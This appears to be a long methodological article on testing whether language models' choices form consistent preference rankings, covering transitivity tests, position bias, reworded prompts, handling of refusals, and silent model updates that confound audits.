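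A system that follows its ranking in 60% of answers needs about 340 answers per pair to pass with 95% probability when there are three options, and about 730 when there are 20, according to a normal approximation. Certifying a cycle at the same frequency takes a similar number of repeats, so proving consistency takes about as many answers as proving inconsistency when answers are noisy, but not when the system is deterministic.

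The test also allows two neighbours in the ranking to be exactly tied, as long as neither is tied with a third option. If all three options in a triple are exactly tied, weak stochastic transitivity holds, but no number of answers can reliably confirm it, because a system with a slight cycle can be arbitrarily close to a three-way tie. In Toyoda's simulations, the test never wrongly passed a system with a cycle of 60% majorities in 2,000 runs at any setting, even with only 100 answers per pair. The test requires the same number of answers for every pair, and logs with missing pairs remain an open problem.

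In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) shift the burden of proof in a similar way for spending. Their null hypothesis is that the consumer behaves randomly, represented by permuting the data, and they accept approximate utility maximization only if the evidence against randomness is strong enough. If a consumer does approximately maximize utility, the probability that the test rejects randomness approaches 100% as the number of purchases grows. But random behavior is the same crude benchmark that Bronars used, so rejecting it is weaker evidence of consistency than passing Toyoda's test, whose null hypothesis includes every intransitive system.

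### A dispute over language models' values

Two studies of language models show how much finding no contradictions depends on the questions asked. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models forced choices between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid striking the Earth. They asked most prompts ten times at temperature 1 and presented each pair in both orders. They fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which every outcome has an average utility and its own amount of variation.

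The fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately. The probability of a cycle in randomly sampled triples also fell with scale, to below 1% for the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as language models grow.

When researchers fitted utilities to AI models' choices, they found that some models answered "A" whichever option came first. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car. When the researchers raised the sum to $10,000, it picked the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it picked the car in both. They treated the fixed answer as indifference and counted it as a 50–50 split. The fitted utilities then predicted held-out choices markedly better. This is reasonable evidence that the order effect occurs when the model values the options about equally, and that it does not replace the model's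 preferences altogether.

A cycle rate below 1% is strong evidence that a system has a coarse order of preferences, but little evidence that it has a fine one. For example, a system could sort the 500 outcomes into five grades of 100 and always pick the higher grade, but have a fixed, randomly chosen answer for every pair within a grade. Only triples that lie entirely within one grade could then be cyclic. These make up 3.9% of all triples, and on average a quarter of them would be cyclic. The system would therefore produce cycles in about 0.98% of all triples, even though it has no ranking for about a fifth of the pairs.

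The choice of pairs also matters. After a random start, Mazeika and colleagues mainly compared outcomes that had similar fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons. This places close outcomes efficiently, but it rarely revisits pairs that the fit places far apart, where a reversal would create the most cycles. Their procedure also has an optional last step that fills in missing answers that the fitted model predicts with high confidence. These answers agree with the fitted ranking by construction, so they are not independent evidence for it.

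Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested finer distinctions. They took 100 of the same outcomes and used Claude Opus 4.6 to turn each into a ladder of seven versions, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. An online summary from MINT, the laboratory behind the study, shows a ladder for ten minutes of human happiness that runs from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness the person has ever felt. To screen out badly designed ladders, Ajayi and colleagues kept only those that passed two further checks and whose intended order another model, GPT-5.5, could recover exactly.

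They compared every version with 30 fixed outcomes, 20 times each, at temperature zero and with the order reversed half the time. This took about 420,000 calls for each of 16 model configurations. A model that prefers each version to the one below it should pick the better version over a fixed outcome at least as often as the worse one. Each pairing of a ladder with a fixed outcome gives a curve of seven win rates, and the main score is the share of curves that never fall as the versions improve.

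In direct comparisons within a ladder, the models picked the better version 97.3% of the time on average. Against the fixed outcomes, only 59.5% of the win-rate curves rose or stayed level at every step up the ladder. For example, when GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between degrees of human happiness and saving an alligator from death, its win rate for happiness fell at two of the six steps. These falls conflict with the models' own direct comparisons, so the evidence doesn't depend on anyone else's values.

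Ajayi and colleagues also found that larger models did not consistently score higher. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the mid-sized model scored higher than the largest, with or without reasoning. Models usually scored higher when allowed to reason before answering.

| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Curves with a significant upward trend, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
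| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

The last two columns suggest that flat curves may explain part of the gain. A curve that stays at 0% or 100% for all seven versions never falls, so it counts as coherent. A model that would save a child's life before accepting any kind of kayak should produce such a curve, but that curve barely tests how the model ranks kayaks. With reasoning on, all six models had fewer curves with a significant upward trend, as would happen if more curves were flat. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, and its average curves were notably flat.

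The score also counts a fall from 95% to 90% as a failure, although the model still prefers both versions to the fixed outcome. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, but only a fall that crosses 50% creates a majority cycle. Chance could also cause some falls. If the 20 answers were independent and the true win rate rose from 50% to 60% between two versions, the observed rate would still fall about a fifth of the time. At temperature zero the answers should vary less than that, but then 20 answers provide little more information than two, one for each order. Ajayi and colleagues define several checks for chance, such as counting only falls between clearly separated win rates, but the 59.5% figure does not include them.

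Two of their more specific findings deserve caution. The GLM-4.5 base model, which has had no training as an assistant, scored only 10.1%. But they scored it from its token probabilities, which almost never tie exactly, so even a minute fall counted against it, while they scored the other models from counts out of 20, which could tie. They also report that scores were lowest for personal freedom (three ladders) and religion (one ladder) and highest for life and species (four ladders). These are too few ladders to show which values models hold least coherently.

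Despite these reservations, the study is good evidence that many models lack a reliable fine ranking, though it doesn't refute the coarse one. Ajayi and colleagues found that a version's place on its ladder helped to predict held-out choices for 95.1% of ladders. If falls occurred independently at each of the six steps, a score of 59.5% would mean that about 8% of steps went the wrong way. The system with five grades would show the same general pattern in both studies, with few cycles among random triples and frequent reversals between outcomes of similar value. To tell such a system from one with a complete ranking, an analyst has to choose triples of outcomes close in value, because only about one random triple in 26 would fall within a single grade.

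## Whether reworded prompts offer the same options

The three lines about Avery, Blake and Casey form a cycle only if Avery is the same option in lines 1 and 3. A defender of the model can deny that, because the prompt listed Avery first, with Blake as the alternative, in line 1 and second, with Casey as the alternative, in line 3. If the model's preferences depend on those differences, the log contains two options called Avery, and the model can consistently choose one and reject the other.

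This defence works for a log of any length. If the analyst labels each option with its menu, its position and the wording of the prompt, the three lines contain six options instead of three, and each appears only once. A ranking that puts the three winners above the three losers fits all three choices. In a longer log, each labelled option still belongs to a single prompt, so the analyst can rank the options within each prompt and then join these rankings in any order. If the model answers the same prompt differently on different calls, adding the time of the call to the label removes that contradiction too.

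Repeated answers don't help, because the triangle condition applies to three pairs drawn from the same three options, and after the relabelling no two pairs share an option. No number of choices can show an inconsistency until the auditor says which options are the same.

If the analyst counts only some differences between prompts as changing the options, the test is weaker but can still detect inconsistency. Suppose the analyst treats Avery listed first and Avery listed second as different options but ignores every other difference. Every choice is then between a first-listed candidate and a second-listed one, so three choices cannot form a cycle. Four choices can if there are four candidates: the first-listed Avery beats the second-listed Casey, who beats the first-listed Blake, who beats the second-listed Drew, who beats the first-listed Avery. With three candidates, a cycle takes six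 choices, one for each pair in each order.

### Any behaviour maximizes something

Rohin Shah makes the same point about agents in general in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. He shows that any system maximizes some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action, and let U(h, a) equal 1 if the system would do a after h, and 0 otherwise. The system then scores 1 at every step, the highest possible score. Shah concludes that theorems about coherent choice cannot show, by themselves, that an advanced AI system will pursue goals.

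Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, describes a money pump in which an agent pays 50 dollars to go from San Francisco to San Jose, 50 more to go to Berkeley, and another 50 to return to San Francisco. If the agent has preferences over whole histories, it may like travelling in circles. If it has preferences over states of the world, it still never returns to quite the same state, because it is older and has new memories. Ngo later lost confidence in the definitions he used for these two cases, but not in the broad argument. A language model that gets each question in a new call has no memory of earlier offers, but something else in the world will always have changed.

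Some preferences over histories are reasonable, which is a reason not to ban them all. Ngo's example is an author who wants at least one person to read a book every year for a thousand years. No single snapshot of the world would show whether the author succeeded.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts his argument as technically sound but objects that a utility function that only restates the behaviour is no shorter than a list of the behaviour and predicts nothing new. The same objection applies to logs in which each prompt's options get their own labels. Recording a model's picks for all 190 pairs of 20 candidates takes 190 yes-or-no facts. If one ranking of the candidates explains every pick, 62 facts are enough, and an analyst who knows the ranking can predict unlogged picks. With separate labels, a ranking still fits the picks,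 but it takes 190 facts to record and doesn't help a firm predict what its model will do next.

### Good reasons to respond to the menu

The auditor can't simply declare that a candidate or a product is the same option in every prompt. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen called the idea of internal consistency "essentially confused". He argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

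Bossert and Suzumura (2008) recount two of Sen's examples in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*. In one, a dinner guest who would like an apple takes nothing when the basket holds only one, because it is rude to take the last, but takes one when the basket holds two. In the other, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays home after learning that the acquaintance is also offering cocaine. Neither person seems irrational, yet each pair of choices fails the two-choice test from earlier, because adding an option reverses the choice between two others.

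The two examples call for different treatment in an audit. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) separates criteria that depend on the menu from information that the menu supplies. The rule against taking the last apple depends on what else is in the basket. The tea drinker cares what kind of person the host is, which doesn't depend on the menu, and the offer of cocaine is evidence about that. Luce and Raiffa gave an older example of a menu supplying information in 1957. A restaurant customer orders fish when the choice is steak or fish, then switches to steak on hearing that the kitchen also serves frog's legs and snails, because only good restaurants serve those and only good restaurants cook steak properly.

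If an added option seems to change a choice because it conveys information, an analyst can test that explanation by including the information in every prompt. If the customer already knows that the restaurant is good and still switches when snails are on the menu, what the snails suggest about the restaurant does not explain the switch. Similarly, a hiring model might switch from Avery to Blake when the firm adds an experienced director's resume, because the director's application suggests a more senior post. If every prompt states the seniority of the post, that inference can no longer explain a switch. Adding information would not help with a purchasing agent instructed to buy the mid-priced product, because which product is mid-priced depends on the products offered.

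### Which differences may count

Philosophers call the relabelling move reindividuation, and as Filipović notes in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, they often use it to defend transitivity against counterexamples. In a well-known case from John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991), Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He can explain the cycle by saying that staying at home is cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. If "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of the mountains" count as separate options, his preferences form a ranking from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of the mountains.

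Broome objected that if such distinctions are always available, no set of preferences can violate transitivity. He proposed counting two options as different only if they differ in a way that could justify preferring one to the other. Cowardice might be such a difference, but the position of a resume on the page is not.

Hadrien Mamou, in *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, thinks that Broome expects too much of decision theory. In his view, the theory presupposes a description of the options that already captures everything relevant to the agent, and does not cover how to arrive at that description. He may be right about the theory, but an auditor still has to write the description.

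The standard could also be the chooser's own point of view. Hudík, in *When x Becomes x′*, defines two options as the same for a chooser if they match in every perceived characteristic the chooser pays attention to. For most people, a stick of butter before its expiry date and the same stick afterwards are then different options. This definition is sensible for predicting choices but too lenient for an audit. A model that always picks the first resume pays attention to position, so on Hudík's definition it has a consistent ranking in which first-listed candidates come top. The employer and the candidates want to know whether the model ranks the people themselves. Broome's limit fits that question better, although it requires a judgement about what justifies a preference, which is the sort of outside standard that Sen said was unavoidable.

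### Fixing the equivalences before the test

Bhattacharyya and colleagues build this judgement into their formal framework. For each option x, the analyst specifies when choosing x from menu A is equivalent, in the respects that matter, to choosing x from menu B. Treating every such pair as equivalent gives the ordinary theory, while treating none as equivalent gives the empty relabelling. They add that their framework does not answer Sen, because the analyst still needs to know the chooser's motives to decide which pairs are equivalent.

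In Bossert and Suzumura's more direct approach, the analyst lists the options that a norm forbids choosing from each menu. A ranking then explains a log if each chosen option ranks at least as high as every *permitted* option on its menu. In the apple example, the only forbidden choice is the last apple. A guest who takes nothing when one apple is left has no other permitted choice and so reveals no preference. Taking an apple when there are two shows that the guest ranks an apple at least as high as nothing, and a ranking with apples on top fits both choices.

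An auditor should write the list before seeing the log, so that the model's choices can violate it. An auditor who writes it afterward could forbid every option that the model rejected, and any log would pass. The list should state which changes leave the options the same (for example, order, font and synonyms), which make them different (for example, a new job description), and which norms apply.

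The auditor can then test invariance separately from transitivity. Invariance requires the model to pick Avery over Blake equally often however the prompt presents them. A model can pass either test and fail the other. If the prompts always list candidates alphabetically, a model that picks the first one will produce a transitive log, but it will fail the invariance test because every choice reverses when the order is reversed. A model whose choices form the same cycle in both orders passes the invariance test but fails the transitivity test.

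For a single pair, detecting a fall in Avery's share from 60% to 40% when the order is reversed takes about 160 answers in each order, with a 5% false alarm rate and 95% power. An analyst who can read the choice probabilities directly needs two queries.

### Seven moral principles in two orders

Wasson and colleagues show how much this matters in their study of moral violations. They asked five models which of two violations, each described in one sentence, was worse. Each violation breached one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. The sentences were grouped into six blocks of seven, running from the most to the least severe by human ratings. Each block gave 21 pairs, and the models saw every pair in both orders. The first-token probabilities therefore formed 60 sets of 21, one for each combination of model, block and order.

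| Standard | Sets that met it, of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking has at least half the probability on its side in every pair | 36 (60%) |
| One ranking has at least 90% on its side in every pair | 8 (13%) |
| Some mixture of rankings produces the probabilities | 13 (22%) |

GPT-5.2 accounted for six of the eight sets that met the 90% standard. Only 0.24% of all possible patterns of majorities among seven options are transitive, so a model with random majorities would almost never meet the first standard, and the 60% figure is clear evidence of some order. The third figure is harder to interpret because the probabilities have no sampling error, so the test counts any departure from every mixture beyond a tiny numerical tolerance as a failure.

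A ranking that meets the first standard may not reflect moral preferences. Reversing the order of the sentences changed either the ranking or the list of cyclic triples in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. In eight of the 30, it changed whether the model met the first standard. Some changes were small. In GPT-5.2's first block, only sanctity and authority swapped places. On the fifth block, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash met the first standard in both orders with almost opposite rankings. Physical care moved from worst violation to least bad, loyalty moved from least bad to worst, and the model's preference reversed in 20 of the 21 pairs. In those 20 pairs, the model favoured the same position both times, so its two transitive rankings came almost entirely from the order of the sentences.

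### Why pooling made the models look transitive

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles, which came from six blocks and two orders. After averaging, four of the five models met the first and third standards. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, much as most people do. Gemini's averaged probabilities fitted a mixture of rankings, although none of its 12 separate sets of probabilities did.

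The main reason is that opposite biases cancel. Suppose a hiring model slightly prefers Avery to Blake and both to Casey, and picks the first-listed candidate 95% of the time when it prefers that candidate and 85% of the time when it prefers the other. The first order lists Avery before Blake, Blake before Casey, and Casey before Avery.

| Choice | First order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
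| Avery over Blake | 95% | 15% | 55% |
| Blake over Casey | 95% | 15% | 55% |
| Casey over Avery | 85% | 5% | 45% |
| Sum | 275% | 35% | 155% |

The majorities form a cycle in the first order and the opposite cycle in the reversed order. If the choices came from a mixture of rankings, the three frequencies around a cycle would sum to between 100% and 200%, but the sum falls outside that range in both orders. Averaging the two orders moves every frequency close to one half, which brings the sum well inside the range and leaves the faint preference to determine each majority. The averaged frequencies pass both tests, and their majorities give the ranking Avery, Blake, Casey.

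Pooling can also add majority cycles. The average of Llama 4's 12 sets contained 11 cyclic triples out of 35, though no single set contained more than five.

Wasson and colleagues call the pooled rankings an artefact and report that they matched none of the individual sets. In their results, this is true of every model except GPT-5.2, whose pooled ranking matches the one it gave for the fourth block in both orders.

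Averaging over two orders is a reasonable way to estimate which option a model favours once position effects cancel out. It does not show that the model applies that ranking in any single call, and a candidate gets only one call. Averaging over blocks, however, treats different questions as the same. The loyalty violation was an American ambassador joking abroad about the stupidity of Americans in one block, and a mayor praising a neighbouring town in another. The human raters also judged the physical-care violation more severe than the loyalty violation in every block, so the models' agreement about first and last place may reflect the severity of the violations described more than the principles behind them.

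### Economic content and irrelevant features

The twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested on investments look far more orderly. When one portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk, every model favoured it every time. Transitivity scores were 0.957 or higher for all but Claude 4.5 Haiku, which scored 0.857.

Irrelevant features did affect some models' choices. Buchanan and Foster included a placebo in which options A and B were the same portfolio. Their index is 1 if the model splits its probability equally between the two labels and 0 if it puts all of it on one. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836, equivalent to a split of about 58 to 42, but GPT-4o scored 0.009 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet 0.000. Buchanan and Foster see no economic harm in this, because the investor gets the same portfolio either way. In hiring, a similar bias would make one of two equally good candidates lose the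 job because of the order in which they were presented.

To remove the effect of position from the other tests, they showed each menu in both orders and took half the difference between the two log-odds of A over B. Suppose the log-odds are 1.5 in one order and −0.5 in the other. Swapping the order reverses the sign of the preference between the portfolios but not of the bonus for being option A, so half the difference, 1.0, is the preference alone. The remaining 0.5 of the 1.5 is the bonus. The high transitivity scores were therefore measured after correcting for position, the kind of averaging Wasson and colleagues warn about. The two studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline figures, and investments described by two numbers are also much easier to rank than moral violations.

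The effect of adding a third, worse portfolio varied widely between models. On an index where 1 means no change in the odds between the original two, Gemma 4 31B scored lowest, at 0.122, and Llama 3.1 8B highest, at 0.920. If the effect were the same on every menu, the odds would change by a factor of about 15 for Gemma and 1.17 for Llama. But Gemma is also much more decisive. By the study's estimates, one extra unit of utility, roughly a percentage point of return, multiplies its odds by 4.4, compared with 1.04 for Llama. In utility, Gemma's shift is therefore about 1.8 units and Llama's about 4.1. For the same shift in utility, a more decisive model scores lower on the index, so a low score doesn't by itself mean that the third portfolio caused a larger shift in utility.

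A test on film recommendations found the same gap between pairs and longer menus. Upadhyay reports in *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* that four small open models violated transitivity in 5% to 13% of cases and Sen's contraction condition in 37% to 65%. The contraction condition requires the winner from a long list to also win from any shorter list that includes it. An audit that used only pairs would have missed most of the inconsistencies.

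### Paraphrases and roles

Andrews proposes that the tester write the formal choice problem first, then generate several descriptions of it and test the answers together. He counts contradictions between answers to different descriptions as inconsistencies. His advice to keep the role fixed within each batch still applies.

Under Broome's limit, two options count as different only if the difference between them gives a reason to prefer one. Asking which candidate is "better suited" instead of "a better fit" gives no reason to change the answer. Asking the model to act for a cautious investor instead of a bold one does, because the role changes whose interests the choice serves. Some cases are harder to judge because a paraphrase can change the content by accident. "Team lead" and "head of the team", for example, may be two names for one job or two different jobs. Writing the formal problem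 first lets reviewers check each description against it before the model receives any of them.

Paraphrases also increase the number of answers needed. Three pairs in two orders and three wordings make 18 prompts. At the 350 answers per prompt that a 60% majority requires, the total is 6,300, compared with 1,050 for the same pairs in one order and one wording. The extra answers let the auditor distinguish a model that follows a cycle under every wording from one that has a different ranking for each. Both contradict a single ranking of the candidates, but only the first has an intransitive preference in the ordinary sense.

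### What to do with refusals

The auditor also has to decide in advance what each kind of non-answer means. "They are equally good" is a tie, logged as a weak preference in both directions. "I can't compare them" expresses no preference, so it counts against completeness, and also against transitivity if other choices already imply a preference between the two. A refusal that follows from a safety rule is not evidence of how the system ranks the candidates. Bossert and Suzumura's method suits this case, because the auditor lists the comparisons that the rule forbids and tests the rest. The method requires at least one permitted option on every menu, so the prompt should offer "decline" as an explicit answer. A refusal that no listed rule covers then counts as choosing "decline" over both candidates.

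When a model answers the same question repeatedly, how the auditor counts refusals can change whether an option has a majority. Suppose a model picks Avery 48% of the time, picks Blake 32% and declines 20%. If the auditor drops the refusals, Avery's share is 60%, which looks like a safe majority. But Avery's share is 48% if the model would have picked Blake each time it declined, and 68% if it would have picked Avery. The auditor should claim a majority for an option only if it still has one when every refusal is counted against it.

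In the moral study, Gemini occasionally gave some probability to "Both" or "Neither", but never more than 0.074%, which is negligible. But Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens outside the investment menu. Some of those tokens could be formatting, such as an asterisk before the letter, rather than a refusal or a tie, so the log should record the tokens themselves.

### One log, six verdicts

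In this invented log, every prompt lets the model decline, the model reports whenever it ranks two options equally, and it gives the same answer each time a prompt is repeated word for word.

| Line | Job title in the prompt | Listed first | Listed second | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team lead | Avery | Blake | Avery |
| 2 | Team lead | Blake | Casey | Blake |
| 3 | Head of the team | Casey | Avery | Casey |
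| 4 | Head of the team | Avery | Casey | Casey |
| 5 | Team lead | Avery | Casey | Declines |

The verdict depends on which options the auditor treats as the same and on the meaning of line 5.

| Options that count as different | Line 5 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Different candidates only | Left out | Inconsistent: lines 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle |
| Also the same candidate in different positions | Left out | Consistent |
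| Also the same candidate under different job titles | Left out | Consistent: Avery, Blake, Casey for team lead; Casey, Avery for head of the team |
| Also the same candidate under different job titles | A tie | Inconsistent: lines 1 and 2 put Avery strictly above Casey |
| Also the same candidate under different job titles | A choice of "decline" | Inconsistent: Avery beats "decline" in line 1 and loses to it in line 5 |
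| Every option in every line | Any of these | Consistent, as every log would be |

The second and last codings fail Broome's test, because neither a resume's position nor its line number could justify a preference. Choosing among the others requires facts outside the log. If the firm uses the two titles for the same job, the first row applies and the model is inconsistent. If the head of the team also controls a budget, the titles describe different jobs, and the choice of coding then depends on why the model declined in line 5. A safety rule against comparing Avery with Casey could be the reason only if it covers just one of the two jobs, because the model compared them in lines 3 and 4.

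Three pairs, two orders and two titles make 12 prompts, and the log contains five of them. The model's choices on the other seven would show whether it has a complete ranking for each title and whether order affects that ranking. They could not show whether the two titles mean the same job. The firm has to tell the auditor that before the test begins.

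## Whether answers from different model versions come from one chooser

Suppose nobody disputes the prompts behind lines 1 to 3, but the provider updated the model between line 2 and line 3. Version 1 ranks the candidates Avery, Blake, Casey, so it picked Avery over Blake in line 1 and Blake over Casey in line 2. Version 2 ranks them Casey, Avery, Blake, so it picked Casey over Avery in line 3. The log contains a cycle, although each version's choices are consistent with its own ranking.

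If the tester had asked each question 1,000 times before moving to the next, with the update again just before the third, every pick in the cycle would have a frequency of 100%, as in the earlier log that pooled two sources. If the update had arrived one question earlier, version 2 would have picked Casey over Blake, and the whole log would have fitted version 2's ranking.

In a longer log, an update can create many false cycles. Suppose two versions with unrelated rankings of 20 candidates each answer a random half of the 190 pairs. A triple can be cyclic only if its three pairs are split between the versions, which has probability 3/4. The version that answered two of the pairs must rank their shared candidate between the other two (probability 1/3), and the other version must order the remaining pair the opposite way (probability 1/2). On average, one triple in eight is therefore cyclic,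 half the rate for answers chosen by coin toss. If the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent candidates, there are no cycles.

Pooling can also hide a real cycle. Suppose the provider tries out version 2 on 10% of calls, chosen at random.

| Choice | Version 1 | Version 2 | Pooled log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avery over Blake | 90% | 80% | 89% |
| Blake over Casey | 90% | 80% | 89% |
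| Casey over Avery | 10% | 80% | 17% |
| Sum | 190% | 240% | 195% |

The pooled log satisfies both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle condition, even though version 2 violates both. The pooled frequencies would violate the triangle condition only if version 2 handled more than 20% of calls, and weak stochastic transitivity only if it handled about 57% or more. If the log records the version, the auditor can test version 2 separately. In a log with 350 answers per pair, about 35 per pair would come from version 2, which is just enough to detect a cycle this strong.

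### What random assignment protects against

Suppose instead that the provider flips a coin on every call to choose between the two consistent versions at the start of this section. The service always picks Avery over Blake, but picks Blake over Casey only half the time and Casey over Avery half the time. These frequencies sum to exactly 200%, which a mixture of rankings can produce. By the averaging argument above, the service could now violate the triangle condition only if at least one of the versions did. A single pass through the three pairs would still contain a cycle a quarter of the time, so three answers are still too few to show that a version is inconsistent.

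Testers can rarely control which version answers. Shuffling the questions protects against a model update partway through the test, but not against a provider that chooses the model based on the question. If a router sends short resumes to a small model and long ones to a large model, each model's share of the answers varies from pair to pair, even when the questions are shuffled.

Random assignment also helps show whether the version caused a difference in answers. If version 1 answered in March and version 2 in April, a system prompt introduced in April could have caused the difference. If both versions answered the same shuffled questions over the same weeks, with everything else equal, the version is the likely cause.

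### What can change behind one name

Some publicly announced updates keep the model's name. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company changed the response style of GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API on 28 May 2026. In June 2025, it withdrew a new snapshot of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. A log of o4-mini's choices from that period could contain answers from the old version, then the new one, then the old one again.

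A provider can also change the behaviour without changing the model. In January 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational personality through its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Reasoning settings can also change. In January 2026, OpenAI unintentionally reduced the time that GPT-5.2 spent thinking at its "Extended" setting, and did not restore it until 4 February.

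Memory makes the chooser depend on the user. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* recommends turning on memory and search of past chats so that a new model can adapt to the user's preferences. Two recruiters who ask the same question may get answers shaped by their own past decisions. Similarly, a search tool makes the chooser depend on the day if it returns different pages on different days.

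Routing means that one product name can cover several models. When paying ChatGPT users reach their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the service switches them to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. A tester using the app could therefore trigger a change of model by asking many questions. Routing can also go wrong. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

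Identical software can give different answers at identical settings. Computers round after each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps matters. A computer that keeps three significant digits gets 100 for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 if it adds from left to right, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on traffic, and the batch size can change the order of the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different kinds of processor. Chauvin and colleagues recorded the probabilities that GPT-4.1 gave to possible first tokens after the prompt "x", and found that they fluctuated around their averages for two weeks.

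At temperature zero, such tiny fluctuations can change a choice only when the two options are nearly tied, but three nearly tied pairs could produce a cycle. The auditor can check for this by slightly improving the rejected option, as with the cheaper Avery.

| Source of change | What determines who answers | Does shuffling the questions help? |
|---|---|---|
| Update or new system prompt | The date | Yes |
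| Memory | Earlier conversations | No, the tester needs a fresh session without memory |
| Routing | The question, the user's limits or the traffic | Not if the router reads the question |
| Numerical variation | Other requests on the server | Usually, because it acts as noise |

### What providers keep fixed

Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights (the learned numbers that define a model) behind a model ID will not change. From the Claude 4.6 generation on, this applies to IDs without a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-6. For some earlier models, an ID without a date is an alias for the latest dated snapshot, so an auditor should log the dated ID.

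The promise does not cover the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the weights. Anthropic may change these, and it warns that such changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. A fixed ID therefore rules out the version change in the opening example, but the chooser could still change in other ways.

Providers also retire fixed snapshots. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company will give at least 60 days' notice before retiring public models, and acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and shut it down on 30 November. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, and may give as little as two weeks for previews. However, its schedule gives only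 three months' notice for snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. An auditor who finds a suspicious cycle may therefore have only weeks to collect the repeated answers needed to confirm it.

Anthropic has also removed the temperature setting from the API version dated 21 October 2026, so testers who use that version can't set it to zero to get the most likely answer. They have to repeat each question and estimate how often the model gives each answer at whatever sampling settings Anthropic uses.

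### How often models change

The best-known early evidence is *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The study is now mainly of historical interest. It did not detect silent changes because, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, the versions it compared were openly different.

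In a 2025 study, researchers looked for unannounced changes by sending the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models. They recorded the probabilities of the first token in each reply and identified 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 were in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details of suspected changes, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply.

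The endpoints averaged 0.86 suspected changes a year. At that rate, if changes arrive independently, a one-week test has a 1.6% chance of spanning a change and a year-long business log has a 58% chance. Rates ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero at 19 OpenAI endpoints. The OpenAI endpoints were observed for a combined 6.9 years, so their true rate could still be as high as about 0.43 a year. Some of the 37 suspected changes may have affected only infrastructure, and small changes probably went unreported because the threshold was strict.

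In their 2026 study, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. Customers who did not read the changelog would have logged the new model's choices under the old model's name.

### Testing whether two batches match

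When the version is unknown, an auditor can test whether two batches of answers could have come from the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) measures the distance between the batches, then shuffles the answers between them many times and recalculates it. If the batches came from the same model, shuffling should make little difference to the distance. The result counts as a change if the original distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

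For long answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two texts have the same token. Choices from a menu allow a simpler distance. *AgentProv* (2026), which tests how AI agents select tools, treats two answers as alike only if they give the same option in reply to the same question. For one pair of candidates, the squared distance between two batches of answers is then 2(p − q)², where p and q are how often the first and second batches pick Avery. If p is 60% and q is 40%, it is 0.08. With enough answers, this measure can detect any difference in choice frequencies.

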